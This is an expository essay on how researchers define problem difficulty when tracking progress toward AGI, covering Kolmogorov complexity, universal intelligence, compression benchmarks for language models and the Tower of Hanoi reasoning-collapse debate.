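# Measuring progress toward AGI with harder and harder problems: how difficulty is defined and where the measures fail

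## What it means to track progress by harder problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many researchers judge progress toward AGI by the hardest problems that AI systems can solve. They collect problems, test AI systems on them, and write harder ones once the systems solve most of the old ones. At different times they have used chess, school arithmetic and graduate-level science questions. The method may well be sound, but it depends on what "harder" means, and researchers use the word in at least five different senses.

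Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. Definitions still differ. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and state that their score does not directly predict automation. Expert surveys often ask about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. A system could meet one of these standards years before the other, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions.

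A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A score of 70% means little on its own, so researchers also want a human baseline, meaning the scores people get on the same problems under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and tools. They would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what share of them the system beats. A different sample would give a different baseline. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. That seems too strong for practical purposes, because a baseline can be useful without being the only possible one. But calling a system "above human level" is nearly meaningless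 without specifying which humans.

### Why researchers wanted a graded measure

The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, has no levels of difficulty. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

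A test like this might show that AGI has been achieved, but it is of little use before then. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the programs of the day were so far from passing that the test gave research hardly any guidance, and that almost nobody was working toward it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues made the same complaint about many human-centred tests, which give only a yes or a no, and up to then the answer had always been no. Two programs that fail such a test get the same result, even if one is far more capable. Goertzel and Wigmore had already called the lack of a good intermediate test a recurrent difficulty of the field in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011). In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Goertzel concluded that recognising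 AGI once it is achieved may be relatively straightforward, while measures of partial progress remain "more controversial and problematic".

A machine later passed the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, in which an interrogator typed to a person and an AI system side by side and then picked the human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona, they picked it in 36%. The interrogators mostly made small talk and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they explained their verdicts, they cited writing style far more often than knowledge.

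A win rate is a strange graded score. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it played against, but nobody would conclude that it was more human than they were. A few lines of instruction also doubled its win rate, with no change to the model.

The obvious fix is a test with levels. In 1999 Matthew Mahoney proposed scoring programs by how far they can compress text, a scale that allows them to be compared with people. According to *Universal Intelligence*, the best compressors of 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can guess what comes next from general knowledge, needed about 1 bit. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) laid out a roadmap toward AGI. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposed a kind of decathlon for machines, with five levels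 in every event. Crowds of volunteers would take the tests to establish four levels of human proficiency, and the fifth level would be for performance beyond those. A computer would generate the problems. In a block-stacking event, for instance, it could vary the number and shape of the blocks, or add wind and earthquakes.

A fixed benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, and a new kind of system may still score higher. They leave human baselines out of the definition, partly because good ones are often missing and partly because systems can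 outscore humans and still differ measurably from one another. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

When a benchmark saturates, its users move to a harder one so that they can keep measuring progress. Suppose last year's best system scored 95% on the old test and this year's best scores 40% on the new one. Anyone who calls that progress assumes that both sets of problems lie on a common scale of difficulty and that the new set is harder.

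### Complexity and difficulty

Difficulty is how hard a problem is for a given solver or group of solvers. It differs from complexity, which is a property of the problem itself and can be described without mentioning a solver. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes a hundred one-digit products, plus the additions, no matter who does it. That count describes the problem's complexity. Changing the solver can reverse which of two problems is harder. The multiplication is slow and error-prone for a person with a pencil but trivial for a computer, whereas for decades a child could recognise a friend's face in a crowd at a glance and programmers could not write down the rules for doing it.

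*A robust measure of complexity* (2025) notes that most of the existing literature treats "difficulty" and "complexity" as synonyms. Researchers who study human work have long disagreed about how to define task complexity. *The relationship between internet user type and user performance* (2015) recounts that in 1988 Campbell found researchers split between a definition independent of the person doing the task and one based on the demands the task makes on that person. He based his own classification on features of the task, such as several possible routes to the goal, several acceptable end states, conflicting goals, and uncertain links between action and result. In 2012, Liu and Li made a similar distinction between objective and subjective complexity. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, cites them and still finds no single accepted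 definition of task complexity.

Difficulty makes sense for a whole class of problems, but every benchmark is only a sample from such a class. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, points out that "30+0" is an easy sum only relative to the task of addition in general. If that one sum were the whole task, a solver could memorise the answer, which would work just as well for a much harder sum. The same is true of any small set of problems. Since a benchmark is a finite list, a lookup table with the right answers would score 100% on it, however hard the problems were for other solvers.

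### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the inference from harder problems to AGI runs as follows.

1. Problems have an order, by complexity or by difficulty.
2. The steps of that order are equal, so one can read speed and distance from it.
3. The order holds for machines as it does for people, so a system that solves hard problems also solves easier ones.
4. A higher score shows more ability, and not better preparation for the test.
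5. Problems with a scorable answer stand for the problems without one.
6. The climb leads to generality.

Conclusion: solving harder problems is progress toward AGI.

"Ability" in the fourth line means what a solver can do, which testers infer from the difficulty of the problems it solves.

The idea that solving harder problems shows progress toward AGI follows almost directly from some definitions of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and some psychologists, who call it "the ability to deal with complexity". It points out that, by the psychologists' definition, the most complex questions in a test need the most intelligence. But the same paper also discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which played an extremely complex game extremely well and could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter's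 own measure rewards success across a wide range of environments, so it gives Deep Blue a very low score. If solving harder problems does lead to generality, something other than the difficulty of a single problem has to explain why.

An order also gives less information than a scale. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that comparison does not guarantee measurement, because some pairs may have no order between them and there may be no natural unit. Similarly, you cannot work out runners' speeds from the order in which they finish a race. An order is enough to claim that this year's system is ahead of last year's, but extending a trend line to a date for AGI requires a scale with equal steps.

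Machines probably don't find the same things hard as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard theory of human mental abilities to divide cognition into ten components worth ten points each, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 a total of 57. It got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which people do all day without trying. Later systems may have a different profile, but this result shows that a system can succeed at problems people find hard and still fail at things they find easy.

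The worry about preparation is older than language models. *Universal Intelligence* describes an imagined machine made up of separate algorithms for the common types of IQ question. Such a machine might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. The AI researcher François Chollet generalised the point in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, a benchmark score measures skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Even a score that preparation has not inflated covers only the problems that somebody managed to write down and mark. Burnell and colleagues favour cognitive tests but insist that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where it will work.

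### The call for a theory of tasks

Thórisson and colleagues argued in 2016 that AI lacks a theory of tasks. Researchers pick tasks case by case and cannot say how a result on one relates to a result on another. They contrasted this with aeronautical engineering. Given the task of flying 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours, an engineer can use physics to turn it into requirements for the aircraft, then raise the wind speed in a simulation and know what that change means.

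They rejected a standard set of tests for all systems because a fixed set goes out of date as systems improve and can be beaten by specialist systems built for it. With a theory of tasks, one could compare two systems that had never attempted the same problem. In their outline, the theory would let researchers compare tasks, move between abstract and concrete versions of them, split them into subtasks, and build new tasks from old parts. It would also provide estimates of the time, energy and cost of errors that a task involves, and describe its complexity in measurable quantities. They deliberately left out the solver's mind, so this would be a theory of complexity in the sense above, from which difficulty for a particular solver might then follow.

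Their worked example is a car on a frictionless surface that must get from position 2 past position 10 within five seconds, using at most 10 joules of energy. At full power it gets there in 2.863 seconds, though the energy runs out after one second. At 0.15 joules per second it would have 8.52 joules left but take 9.865 seconds, missing the deadline. All of this can be calculated from the task description before any agent attempts the task, and one can add hills or wind and recalculate. The method is hard to scale to more complex tasks. They concede that even washing the dishes involves many variables, and for proving a theorem or drafting a contract it is hard to say what the variables would be. They wrote that no such theory existed yet. Ten years later, Burnell and colleagues still see no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

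Researchers rank the difficulty of problems in several ways. Some use the length of the shortest description, so a pattern is more complex if the shortest computer program that produces it is longer. Others count the steps, or the amount of computation, that a solution takes; Hernández-Orallo counts the steps needed to find an acceptable method. A third group uses the time a skilled person needs. This is the basis of the "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI system's predicted success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Others focus on novelty and consider a problem hard when nothing in the solver's past experience or training reveals the answer. Examiners have long used the share of solvers who fail. Description length and step counts don't depend on the solver, at least in theory, but working time, novelty and failure rates do, so rankings based on them can change with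 the solver.

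## Complexity as the length of the shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. Mathematicians write it K(x), where x is usually a string of letters or digits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A string that follows a simple rule has a low K even if it is long, while a string with no rule has a K of roughly its own length. The definition doesn't refer to a solver, which makes it appealing for ranking problems for people and machines on the same scale.

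The regular series "abcabcabcabcabcabcabcabc" and the irregular series "qhwzkbqntfyrdmwvhxojcket" both have 24 letters. In a toy programming language that uses 4 bits for an instruction and 5 bits for each number or letter, the program for the regular series is "repeat the next 3 letters 8 times", followed by a, b and c, which comes to 29 bits. The irregular series has no pattern, so its program has to be "print the next 24 letters", followed by all of them, which comes to 129 bits. If both series were ten times as long, the regular one's program would grow by a couple of bits, to hold the larger count, and the irregular one's would grow by more than a thousand.

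Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt(x), that also charges for running time:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂ steps(p)

This changes little in the example because each program takes about 24 steps, which adds 4.6 bits and makes the totals roughly 34 and 134. Running time matters more when a short program is slow. A 50-bit program that runs for a million steps has a total of about 70, as does a 60-bit program that runs for a thousand.

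A search that Levin also described explains the logarithm in Kt. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each one a share of computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. It reaches a program of length L that needs T steps after about 2^L × T steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is L + log₂ T. Kt therefore estimates the logarithm of the work needed to find the rule from scratch. Hernández-Orallo later built his definition of task difficulty on the same search.

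### Computing K and Kt

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one existed and was a million bits long. Adding a short loop would turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K is above two million. Such strings exist because there are more long strings than short programs. The new program would be barely over a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. In practice, a search through the short programs runs into some that never stop, and there is no general way to tell those from the slow ones.

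Kt avoids this problem because a program's running time adds to its total. The irregular series above has a program with a total of about 134, so any better program must be shorter than 134 bits and finish within 2^134 steps. That leaves a finite number of programs, each with a time limit, so the search ends in theory. In practice it would take too long, since 2^134 is a 41-digit number.

Any file compressor gives an upper bound on K, but a failure to compress a string doesn't show that its K is high. File compressors detect no pattern in the digits of π, for example, even though a short program can print them.

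### Random strings

K is awkward as a scale of difficulty because random strings score highest. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K close to the maximum for its length, but it contains no problem to solve. Nobody can predict the next flip, and reproducing the earlier ones only requires copying them.

Charles Bennett's "logical depth" deals with this by measuring how long the shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to run. The shortest program for the coin flips just prints them and finishes almost at once, so the string is shallow. "Abc" repeated eight times is also shallow. A complete table of best moves for chess endgames is deep because it follows from a page of rules, but only after an enormous amount of calculation.

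Moshe Koppel's "sophistication" splits a description into a part that states the regularities and a part that picks out one object among those that share them. Only the length of the first part counts. In the formal version, that part describes a finite set of strings in which x is a typical member. For the coin flips, the set is "all strings a million digits long", which takes a few words to describe. For the repeated "abc", the set contains only that string, which is also easy to describe. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, as they should. Neither depth nor sophistication is computable, so they are more useful for explaining what K leaves out than for grading an exam.

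### Letter series in order of difficulty

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build an actual test, the C-test, whose questions resemble a common type of IQ question: here is the start of a letter series, continue it. He searched through programs by brute force to find the Kt of each series, sorted the series into grades by the result, and drew the same number at random from each grade. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the scoring rule:

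score = the sum, over grades h, of h^e × (share of the series at grade h that the person continued correctly)

If the exponent e is 0, all grades count equally. If it is 1, a grade of 6 counts three times as much as a grade of 2.

People did worse as the grade rose, and from about grade 8 on almost nobody found the right continuation. Grade 1 and the grades above 7 barely distinguished between people. The scores also correlated with the same people's results on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary, but they are the strongest evidence for the approach, because he computed the grades without using any human results and they still predicted where people would fail. The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence, since letter series are a standard part of IQ tests.

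Legg and Hutter imagined an IQ-test machine, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, discuss a real program of this kind, built around the few formats that most IQ questions take. Relatively simple programs do well on such tests, and Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, concluded that they could do well on the C-test too. Grading the C-test's questions by Kt had put them in a sensible order but had not prevented this.

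### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence of 2007 replaces letter series with every computable environment in which an agent can act and collect rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An environment's weight falls quickly as its description gets longer. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of 1/1,048,576, about a thousandth as much. An agent that goes from complete failure to complete success in the 20-bit environment gains about as much as one that improves by a tenth of a percentage point in the 10-bit environment. At 50 bits the weight is about a trillionth of the 10-bit one. This is nearly the opposite of judging progress by the hardest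 problem solved, because an agent gets a high score by doing well in many simple environments, and success in a single complex one adds almost nothing.

Complex environments may still carry significant weight as a group, because there are more of them. Hernández-Orallo calculates that their combined weight depends on how programs are encoded. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one of the 16 characters reserved to mark the end. Then there are 15 programs of 8 bits and 50,625 programs of 20 bits. If each describes a different environment, the 20-bit group has 82% of the total weight of the 8-bit group. In a code that allows only one program of each length, it would have 1/4,096. The group weights must eventually shrink, or their sum would be infinite, but the theory does not determine how soon. He also thinks it is a mistake to give simple environments more weight, because someone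 who examines a subject over a range of difficulties would normally give the hard questions more weight, or at least no less.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. A theorem shows that an object's K differs between any two general-purpose languages by at most a constant that depends only on the languages, because a program in one can run in the other with an interpreter placed in front of it. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible when K is in the millions, but it may be longer than the rest of the program when the object is a short letter series or a simple environment.

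Universal intelligence is especially sensitive to the choice of machine, since nearly all of its weight lies on environments with short descriptions. It can be rigged with a machine on which the one-bit program "0" means "play chess" and every other program is an old one with a "1" in front. This is consistent with the theorem, because no description grows by more than one bit. But chess now has a weight of one half, so Deep Blue's very low score rises to about half of the maximum. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the formula is a recipe for definitions, which yields virtually any performance measure depending on the machine. Bill Hibbard had pointed out this dependence in 2009, and Hutter returned to it with Jan Leike in 2015.

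Probably nobody would pick the chess machine in good faith, and ordinary programming languages are probably all fairly neutral, so the measure is not absurd. But a person still has to judge which machines are natural, and the theory was meant to avoid such judgements.

### People against a simple learning program

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly because K is not computable, so several groups have built approximations. Shane Legg and Joel Veness sampled random programs and used each one as an environment. They recorded the length of the sampled program rather than the environment's complexity, which let them avoid searching for the shortest program. They noted that this search had taken the C-test over two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an adaptive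 test that moves toward environments whose complexity suits the agent. Their wider project, anYnt, aimed to build tests that could be given to any human, animal or machine and would become more reliable the longer they ran (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The test was a game in which the player moved among three to nine connected cells. A character called Good left positive rewards in the cells and one called Evil left negative rewards, both moving in a repeating pattern. Nobody told the player which was which. There were seven exercises with 350 moves in all, and a player who moved at random would score zero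 on average. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that the characters' appearance wouldn't reveal which was Evil.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference well within chance, so the test could not distinguish people from a simple algorithm. Complexity did predict difficulty, more strongly for Q-learning than for people. The correlation between score and the complexity of the pattern of Good and Evil's moves was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the pattern and measuring the compressed length.

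The set-up explains some of this. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best, while the people, only twenty of them, played without preparation. Still, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mostly blamed the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the results failed to represent the real difference between it and people. This reasoning assumes the answer, but it is hard to fault, just as one would be right to suspect a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. They traced the failure to the distribution of environments, which favours very simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction, social skills or building on knowledge from earlier exercises.

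### Grading a task by its solution

Hernández-Orallo argues that Legg and Hutter extended the C-test in the wrong direction. In a letter series, the rule that generates the series is also the solution, so one number describes both. In an interactive task the two come apart. Imagine a control room with ten thousand flickering dials and one green button that always pays. The room takes a very long description, and the solution is "press the green button". He therefore grades a task by its simplest adequate solution:

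difficulty(μ) = the length of the shortest policy whose expected result in μ is at least 1 − ε

A policy is a program for acting in the task, results range from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall the examiner tolerates.

Under this definition, the control room is easy, and so is any task that rewards the agent whatever it does. The definition also limits how difficult a task each agent can succeed at. A policy 80 bits long cannot succeed at a task of difficulty 81, because its success would make the difficulty at most 80. An examiner can therefore add up an agent's success rates over all difficulties without needing weights to keep the sum finite, and an agent that masters everything up to difficulty 20 scores about twice as much as one that stops at 10. Hernández-Orallo thinks a maximum difficulty of 200 would be more than enough in practice. This definition suits tracking progress by harder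 problems much better than universal intelligence does.

But length alone rates some very hard problems as easy. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for three and a half centuries, yet a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length and stops at the first valid one is quite short, and given unlimited time it would prove any theorem that has a proof. A short program could also, in principle, search every possible chess game to the end. The measure therefore has to include running time again, as Kt does. That removes the ceiling because, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges, a very short policy can then succeed at tasks of any difficulty by running for an enormous number of steps, unless the examiner limits the steps. With a limit, a problem's difficulty depends partly on how much computing the examiner allows.

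Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, tried to grade real benchmarks by the smallest policy that reaches a given score. They trained neural networks of random sizes for equal periods on five datasets, fitted a line relating size to score, and computed complexity from the area under it. CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories, was the most complex, and Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, was the least. The results agreed within the margin of error with a separate estimate from the information content of the images. The ranking is believable, but it applies to neural networks with a fixed amount of training. In the terms used here, Pereyda and Holder measured difficulty for one kind of solver, and they measured complexity only on the assumption that such networks can stand in for solvers in general.

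### Compression tests for language models

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *The KoLMogorov Test*. They gave models a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest Python program that produces it. They liked this task because it offers nearly unlimited problems and nobody can know the shortest programs in advance. Some sequences encoded real speech, Wikipedia text or human DNA. Others came from randomly generated programs, so they followed rules by construction. Any program that ran for more than five seconds counted as a failure, which brings the test a little closer to Kt than to K.

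OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 44.7% of the rule-made sequences, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B for 33.3%. GPT-4o did better on much of the real data, with up to 84% on one audio format, because it copied the input into its programs. The researchers read a sample of the two models' correct programs and found that more than 95% of those for real data contained the input in some form, compared with about 20% for the rule-made sequences. A program that prints its input back is always correct but compresses nothing. On average, the models' correct programs were longer than the files that gzip, a compression tool from the 1990s, made from the same sequences. Both models date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones.

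Yoran and colleagues also trained a small model on a million examples from the generator that produced the rule-made test sequences. It solved 92.5% of those sequences, with programs a little over half the size of gzip's output, but almost none of the real ones. A model can therefore be trained specifically for the rule-made half of the test, despite the claim that nobody can game the metric. The researchers also argue, correctly, that the benchmark cannot saturate, because K is uncomputable and there may always be a shorter program to find. But for the same reason, if scores stopped improving, nobody could tell whether the models had got stuck or had already found the shortest programs.

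Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues report much worse results from newer models in *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They asked for a formula to reproduce each of 100 short strings of zeros and ones. A correct formula earns full weight if it captures a pattern, a tenth if it only lists the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it prints the string back. They then multiply this weight by a factor between 0 and 1 for how far the formula compresses the string. The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1, entirely by listing positions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 got every answer wrong and scored zero.

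Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have regressed in algorithmic reasoning while improving on human-centred benchmarks. Their ranking gives some reason to doubt this, because ChatGPT-4o-Mini, a small and cheap model, scored 0.008 by printing every string back, which puts it above all three newer models. A model that tries to find a rule and gets it wrong scores lower than one that never tries, so part of the apparent decline may be a change in what the models attempt. The researchers also used the plainest possible prompt, with no examples. When they added sequences of whole numbers, the models did considerably better. They attributed this to memory of famous sequences such as the primes and left those sequences out of the main score. That may be right, but the models may also have done better because whole-number sequences usually have a pattern worth finding, while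 many short binary strings don't.

The researchers' own method gets the perfect score of 1.000, which they say is "by design", and it also supplies their estimates of complexity. They ran a very large number of tiny programs, recorded how often each short string came out, and treated the frequent strings as simple. For longer strings, they added up the values of the shorter pieces. This amounts to choosing a reference machine, and for strings this short, the choice can change which ones rank as simpler. The researchers concede that the estimates depend on the size of the pieces, but argue that the models' failures are too broad for such details to matter. That is a fair answer for the models that scored zero, since a formula that produces the wrong string is wrong on any machine.

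## Complexity as the number of steps or the amount of computation

Levin's Kt includes only the logarithm of running time, but many test designers ignore description length and count the steps in the solution. They favour puzzles that can be made any size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. Adding a disk makes the solution longer but leaves the rules unchanged.

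A designer who needs new problems can make a puzzle larger or have a program generate more. A simulator can check every move, and the number of steps required doesn't depend on who is solving. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles partly because exam scores had become hard to interpret. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 edition, but language models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older problems during training.

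### Worst cases and single problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The class P contains problems that some program can solve in a number of steps below a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. NP contains problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

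These classes describe how the worst case at each size grows as the size increases without limit. They give very little information about how hard a single problem is, because any one problem has a program that just prints its answer, much as a solver can memorise the answer to "30+0". Even within an NP-hard class, most of the problems a designer generates may be easy.

The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause consists of three alternatives, at least one of which must be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A random clause rules out one in eight of the possible settings. With 100 variables and 200 random clauses, about three billion billion settings remain on average, and almost any sensible search finds one. With 800 clauses there is almost certainly no solution, and a search reaches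 contradictions so early that it can discard most possibilities without examining them.

The hardest random problems lie in between, at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Roughly half of these have a solution, and a search has to follow each path a long way before the path fails. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque demonstrated this pattern in 1992. A problem with 200 variables and 400 clauses is far easier than one with 100 variables and 426 clauses, even though it has twice as many variables.

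### The Tower of Hanoi and small errors

The Tower of Hanoi has an exact step count. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need 1,048,575.

Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly but occasionally slips, and a single wrong move ruins the attempt. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1).

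| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would usually succeed with eight disks and almost always fail with twelve, even though its ability is the same. A collapse at some size can therefore come from occasional slips and does not necessarily show that the solver doesn't understand the method. Making a tenth as many errors would let it manage ten times as many moves, but that is only three or four more disks. Some researchers also assume a constant failure rate for tasks that they measure in human working time.

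### A collapse on four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a collapse of this kind and saw it as evidence of a limit on reasoning. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate work before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at every size, without tools. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt.

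"The Illusion of Thinking" uses three other puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must change sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

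The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero. As puzzles approached the size where scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped.

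Comparing different puzzles matters more for measuring progress than comparing sizes of the same puzzle. Models solved over half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but consistently failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that need a small fraction of that. Claude was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They concede that computational complexity alone is not enough to determine which problem is harder for a language model, so they use the step count only within a puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise identifies three properties that limit how well such models can learn a puzzle: the growth of the solution, the number of available actions, and how local the effects of a move are.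 If that is right, step counts can rank sizes of the same puzzle by difficulty, but different puzzles need another measure.

### Explanations for the collapse

Critics replied within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the tested models had run into limits on the length of their answers. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. An early replication quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* found a similar limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

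The limit cannot explain most of the failures, though, because the models collapsed at around eight disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Two later experiments count against length as the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and no answer was cut off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

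Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. Shojaee and colleagues had originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted the models as failing them. They later dropped these puzzles but pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat, which never separates an actor from their agent. This doesn't work with a boat for three, and few sequences of moves are legal. As in 3-SAT, the tightness of the constraints matters more than the size of the puzzle.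 Gemini also easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, including the three-pair kind that the earlier models had failed.

The Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen notes that finding a nearly shortest solution takes time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one the simulator graded.

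Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of writing out the solution itself. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else, just as a student who integrates with software doesn't show that they understand integration. They have a point. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model remembers the method but doesn't test whether the model can carry it out, as listing the moves does.

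That makes it less surprising that supplying the method didn't help. The blogger Sean Goedecke objected that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm from their training data. Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying a method for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, didn't help either. But that method was a search that tries legal moves and backs up after dead ends, which can take many more steps than the solution has moves.

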